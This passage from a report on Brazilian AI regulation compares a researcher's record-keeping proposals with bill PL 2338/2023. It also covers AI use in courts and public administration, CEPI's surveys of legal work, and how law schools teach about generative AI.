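Outside members would make a committee more independent, but neither proposal explains what would happen if management ignored its advice. A committee that can only advise might have warned the supermarket chain about career breaks, but it could not have delayed the launch. The committee would be more useful if the company had to record the warning and its reasons for going ahead, since the authority could then read both.

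### Comparison with PL 2338/2023

The bill's record-keeping rules have much in common with Silva's proposal. Under the original 2023 text, published by Senado Federal, a supplier would have to assess the risk of every system before putting it on the market and document the assessment even if the system turned out not to be high-risk. The authority could reclassify the system and order an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured study of how a system may affect people and what the company has done about it. The list of high-risk uses included recruitment, so it would have covered the supermarket's software.

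According to Brasil de Fato (2024), the Senate's version requires impact assessments for high-risk systems, including those used in selection processes such as university entrance exams, while low-risk tools come under the general rules on data protection and fundamental rights. An earlier Brasil de Fato report on the draft, published shortly before the vote, also mentions governance measures to prevent discriminatory bias. Silva's proposal was broader in this respect, because the records he called for were not limited to high-risk systems.

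The joint submission called for assessments of a system's social, environmental, health and economic impacts before, during and after its use. Their comparability would depend on who sets the method. Data Privacy Brasil wants the bill to set a procedure and remove sectoral authorities' power to make rules on it. That would support Silva's aim of comparing companies across sectors.

The 2023 text went further than Silva on explanations. Anyone affected by a system could ask for the criteria behind a decision, the data used and its source, and, where appropriate, the weight given to each criterion. The company would have to answer free of charge, in understandable language, within 15 days, extendable once. The article made no exception for trade secrets, so Ana might have learned more about her rejection than the authority would have under limited disclosure. The Senate's version provides for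 companies to publish the conclusions of impact assessments, subject to trade secrets, so disputes about how much they may withhold are likely to continue.

The 2023 text required internal governance structures and processes to keep systems safe and protect people's rights. It didn't prescribe an ethics committee, which makes it more flexible than the joint submission and closer to Silva's testimony.

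The liability rules changed the most. The 2023 text imposed strict liability for high-risk systems and presumed fault for the rest, so a company would have had to prove it was not to blame. Silva's records would have been most valuable in that second group, because they were the natural way to prove this. The Senate dropped this scheme and left liability to the consumer code, the Civil Code and other existing laws. The factors to consider include a system's autonomy and level of risk. Fault-based liability therefore remains possible in some cases, contrary to what IP.rec and CEPI wanted, and good records could help a company avoid paying damages.

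The Chamber may still change these rules. In *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, a column of 23 November, Leitão (2026) says the large technology companies' strategy is to delay the vote for as long as possible, then remove the bill's substance and leave risk classification and copyright to later regulation. Leaving some technical detail to a regulator would be consistent with Silva's proposals, but postponing the risk categories would be more serious, because companies wouldn't know which systems needed an impact assessment until the regulator acted.

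## AI in courts, public administration, legal work and law teaching

In the Senate, Silva spoke mostly about companies. Public bodies use AI too, and people can't go to a competitor when the state wrongly refuses them a benefit. CEPI addressed public bodies' use of AI in its joint submission with IP.rec.

### The state as a user of AI

IP.rec and CEPI FGV Direito SP asked legislators to pay particular attention to AI in public security and public policy, because it can determine whether people get to exercise their rights at all. They wanted specific rules for public policy, as in the LGPD, which has a separate chapter on how public bodies handle personal data.

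They worried about biased databases and models, about people who lack the technology to use an automated service, and about governments that don't evaluate or monitor what they have automated. They wanted the law to account for these dangers when the state hires professionals and imports technology. A ministry that buys a ready-made system may know little about how the developer trained or tested it, and the contract may be its best chance to demand the kind of records Silva had in mind.

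The two organisations' demand for proof of benefits would also matter a great deal in government. To defend the algorithm that distributed emergency aid during the pandemic, the state would need more than a claim that it was fast. It would need evidence, for example on how quickly the money reached people who were entitled to it and how many of them never received it. However, the submission's wording is that benefits should be "proved or provable", so a government might launch a system first and look for the evidence later. The submission also doesn't specify who would judge that evidence.

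IP.rec and CEPI wanted the law to class the use of facial recognition by the police and the criminal courts as at least high risk. They argued that the technology had repeatedly led to wrongful arrests and convictions, mainly of people from historically subordinated groups, such as Black people. They gave no figures or individual cases. They acknowledged that such failures had led others to call for bans, but didn't ask for one themselves.

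The reasons given in the submission are error and discrimination, which better software and stricter checks could reduce. An objection to the police tracking everybody in a public square would be even stronger if the system never made a mistake. "At least high risk" leaves room for a ban because of such tracking, but the submission contains no argument for one.

The Senate's version of PL 2338/2023 is stricter on one point, because it treats real-time remote biometric identification in public places as an excessive risk. But it makes exceptions, including one for recapturing fugitives. Brazilian police use facial recognition cameras largely to find wanted people, so the exceptions may cover much of their current use.

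### Courts

Silva appears to have said little in public about AI in the courts, and a brief search found no statement of his on the subject. CIAPJ, a different FGV centre from Silva's, studied AI in Brazilian courts and presented preliminary results at an event on the subject, according to the event's proceedings (FGV's *anais*, 2022).

The courts have a strong reason to automate. Barroso and Mello (2025), in *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário*, report more than 80 million pending cases at the end of 2024 and about 39 million new ones that year. Cases took four years on average, even though judges decided more cases than they received. The Supreme Court has built AI tools named Victor, Rafa, VictorIA and MarIA. Barroso and Mello also list people's fears about AI in the courts, including invented information, leaks of confidential data, discriminatory bias and decisions that lack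 empathy.

The main rules are in Resolution 615/2025 of the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which sets administrative policy for the courts. Barroso presided over the council when it adopted the resolution in March 2025, so his article is an insider's account. The resolution sorts uses of AI by risk and prohibits some, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime from their personality or behaviour. It requires human supervision, and judges remain responsible for their decisions. A national committee can review the risk categories. The courts therefore already have roughly the combination Silva wanted from a statute: graded risks, concrete duties and a body that can update them.

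The resolution is less strict about openness. Judges who use generative AI to help write a decision can choose whether to mention it in the text, but the court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics and possible audits. Rayssa Motta (2026), in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*, reported on 2 December that judges' use of AI had risen sharply, and that only 5.5% of them systematically disclose it, according to CNJ data. Because disclosure in the text is optional, most of the others may still be following the rules.

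These internal records resemble the restricted reports Silva proposed for companies, and they have a similar drawback. An auditor can find out how often a judge relied on AI, but the person who lost the case may never know. This matters less than it would with a company, because a judge must give reasons and the losing party can appeal against them, whoever drafted them. It matters more when a mistake is hard to spot, for example if the software omits an important document from its summary of a long case file.

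The joint submission from IP.rec and CEPI would have gone further and required explanations for systems that support a decision, as well as for those that make one. A technical expert would examine how much weight different factors had in the result. That seems feasible for software that sorts cases by subject, but much harder for a language model that drafts a ruling.

### CEPI's studies of legal work

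CEPI has studied technology in the legal professions since 2018. Its first project, the qualitative study *Tecnologia, profissões e ensino jurídico*, examined how AI was reorganising legal tasks and what this meant for legal education. It concluded that machines were mostly replacing people in lower-ranking jobs. In 2020 the centre described a new kind of professional, the legal innovation leader, who plans how a legal organisation adopts new technology and methods.

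The third project included a telephone survey of 400 law firms, conducted between September and November 2022 for CEPI FGV Direito SP's *Formando a advocacia do presente e do futuro* (2023), with a margin of error of five percentage points. The survey left out lawyers who work alone, although about two thirds of the profession is self-employed, so its results apply to firms and not to Brazilian lawyers in general.

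Most firms used fairly ordinary software, such as tools for following court cases (87%) and for legal research (81%). Analytical AI was most common in the largest firms, with 48% of those with more than 100 lawyers using it, compared with 18% of those with 41 to 100. CEPI suggested that cost might explain the gap, but one interviewee said that change happens where people have the right mentality, not necessarily where there is money.

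That comment comes from a separate set of 17 interviews, held in July and August 2022 with organisations such as the Brazilian bar association (OAB), software developers and an association of lawtechs (companies that sell technology for legal work). CEPI had approached 48 organisations. The report also notes that the legal question of which activities are reserved for lawyers directly affects lawtechs.

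The São Paulo section of the bar has taken action against a legal technology company. Aragão (2026), in *A advocacia entre o “Enter” na inovação ou o Delete na IA*, describes the resulting debate about AI's role in legal practice and the limits of regulation.

It isn't clear how much Silva contributed to the 2023 study, which CEPI published under its own name. He and seven colleagues wrote a related paper, in *Relatório temático #2*, that reviews what other writers mean by "soft" and "hard" skills in law (Camelo, Radomysler et al., 2022).

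Silva and Marina Feferbaum were the general coordinators of *Panorama do Legal Operations no Brasil* (Feferbaum, Silva and colleagues, 2025), a study of legal operations, the management and technology work that supports lawyers. This work includes paying suppliers, improving procedures and analysing data about cases. Some lawtechs sell it as a service.

The researchers surveyed organisations in September and October 2024 and received 91 valid responses. Of the organisations that responded, 44 had a legal operations department, 38 had people doing similar work without a department, and nine had neither. The sample can't be used to estimate how common such departments are, because the researchers were looking for organisations that had them. They also interviewed professional associations and carried out case studies. The summary gives a total of 13 cases, but its three groups add up to 11.

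Brazil's volume of litigation appears to have helped the field grow, since companies with thousands of similar lawsuits need someone to manage them. Participants were fairly optimistic about technology and expected it to take over repetitive tasks and free lawyers for more complex ones. But Feferbaum and colleagues found that pressure to cut costs was leading employers to hire more junior people, even though experience was in demand. The optimism comes largely from people with a professional interest in legal operations, so it is weak evidence about what will happen to other lawyers.

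### Legal work since generative AI

CEPI's 2022 figures are now mainly of historical interest. The telephone survey ended in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and individual lawyers can now use AI without their firm buying an expensive system.

In March 2026, six state sections of the OAB, the research institute ITS Rio and the platform Trybe published a newer survey. According to Correio Braziliense (2026), 77% of the legal professionals surveyed use generative AI frequently, and use has grown since the first edition. The 77% isn't comparable with CEPI's figures from 2022, which counted firms that had adopted analytical tools, not people who use a chatbot. People interested in AI may also have been more likely to respond. However, the survey report, *Impacto da IA Generativa no Direito* (2026), cites a broader study from 2024, in which 95% of 20,885 respondents said that technology makes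 lawyers' work easier.

A more worrying result of the 2026 survey is that 41% said they used these tools through personal accounts, without their organisation's knowledge or consent. This is a problem for the technological governance that Silva and Feferbaum recommend. A law firm may have a sensible policy on confidential documents and still not know that a junior lawyer has pasted a client's contract into a personal chatbot account. A ban could make the problem worse by giving people a reason to hide their use, so firms probably need to offer an approved tool as well as a policy.

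CEPI presented its own survey on generative AI in May 2026. The only account found is a summary on a jobs website, AcademicJobs' *A Revolução da IA Generativa no Setor Jurídico Brasileiro*, which is a much weaker source than the study would be. According to the summary, about 80% of the more than 1,800 respondents used the technology very often. Among users, 76% used it to draft court documents and 59% used it for legal research. Only 40% of organisations had clear governance policies. The summary doesn't mention Silva.

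Lopes (2026), in *Pesquisa com 18 mil advogados revela opiniões sobre uso de IA*, describes a study by Brazil's bar association (OAB), Stanford University and the Brazilian institute IDP that compared lawyers' opinions before and after debates on using and regulating AI.

The effect on jobs looks worse than participants in CEPI's legal operations study expected. A press report, *IA revoluciona a rotina dos advogados mas também fecha portas* (2025), says that large firms have increased their capacity while leaving behind lawyers who are unemployed or whose work has lost value. In a March 2026 newspaper article, Bechara and Macedo Jr., who run the law school of the University of São Paulo (USP), describe a São Paulo employment law firm that founded its own legal technology company in 2013 and went from more than 1,000 lawyers to 300, who now work on about 300,000 cases.

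One firm is not enough evidence of a trend across the profession, and the two professors chose this one because its numbers are so dramatic. Mass litigation is also unusually easy to automate because many of the cases are nearly identical. Still, the example fits CEPI's 2018 conclusion that routine, lower-ranking work would be automated first. Brazil has about 1.37 million practising lawyers, or one for every 148 people, so even a modest fall in demand for junior staff would affect many graduates.

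### Teaching law

Silva teaches undergraduates and postgraduates. FGV Direito SP lists courses on digital law, data protection and intellectual property, on contracts in the technology and entertainment industries, and on starting and financing a company. Judging by their titles, these courses treat technology mainly as something lawyers advise on, so a student could learn to negotiate a software contract without learning how to check a chatbot's legal research.

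He also founded two laboratories at the school, the Laboratory of New Technology Companies (LENT) and Labtech. LENT's name suggests that it works with start-ups, which would fit his courses, but the school's profile of him doesn't describe what students do in either laboratory.

CEPI has done some work on teaching with generative AI. *Inteligência Artificial Generativa Na Educação Judicial* (Radomysler, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) draws on the centre's research to identify ethical, legal and teaching problems in the training of judges and to collect good practices. Silva did not co-write it. CEPI doesn't seem to have issued similar guidance for law schools, although it may have done so without attracting much notice.

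Bechara and Macedo Jr. have a more explicit programme for law schools. They want students to:

- learn to use AI tools for legal research
- compare traditional research methods with AI in their own projects
- reflect on simulated legal decisions based on AI
- interpret AI results critically, including their ethical implications
- study real cases in which AI has failed or succeeded.

They also want schools to teach argument, negotiation and teamwork, which they expect employers to keep valuing. The programme is sensible, but lists of tools go out of date quickly. ROSS Intelligence, one of the products they recommend, closed in 2021. Schools would do better to teach students how to test whichever tool they use.

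Their argument for why lawyers will remain necessary is less convincing. They say that law requires reasoned decisions and that machines can't yet make them, but language models already write drafts with detailed legal reasoning. A more durable argument is that somebody has to answer for a decision, which is also why the CNJ keeps judges responsible for what they sign.

USP's law school has begun to work out rules for its own students' use of AI. A commission that includes Juliano Maranhão, who moderated Silva's panel in the Senate, reported on the subject in *Governança de Inteligência Artificial Generativa nas Universidades* (Maranhão, Pela and colleagues). The school also surveyed its students, who considered it legitimate to use AI to revise and organise their work but worried about becoming dependent on it and learning less. The resulting recommendations cover rules, training and teaching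 practices.

CEPI's survey of firms gives some support to the students' concern about learning less. In 2022, 82% of firms agreed at least partly that new graduates made good use of technology, but only 55% agreed that they had good legal knowledge. When CEPI asked which skills were lacking, firms mentioned legal knowledge about twice as often as technology. Those answers predate generative AI, and being good with computers doesn't mean being able to judge a model's output. But a graduate who doesn't know the law will struggle to notice when a chatbot gets it wrong, so a school that cut basic legal subjects to make room for AI training could leave its students worse at using AI. Bechara and Macedo's second exercise avoids this problem by requiring students to do their own research before comparing it with the machine's.
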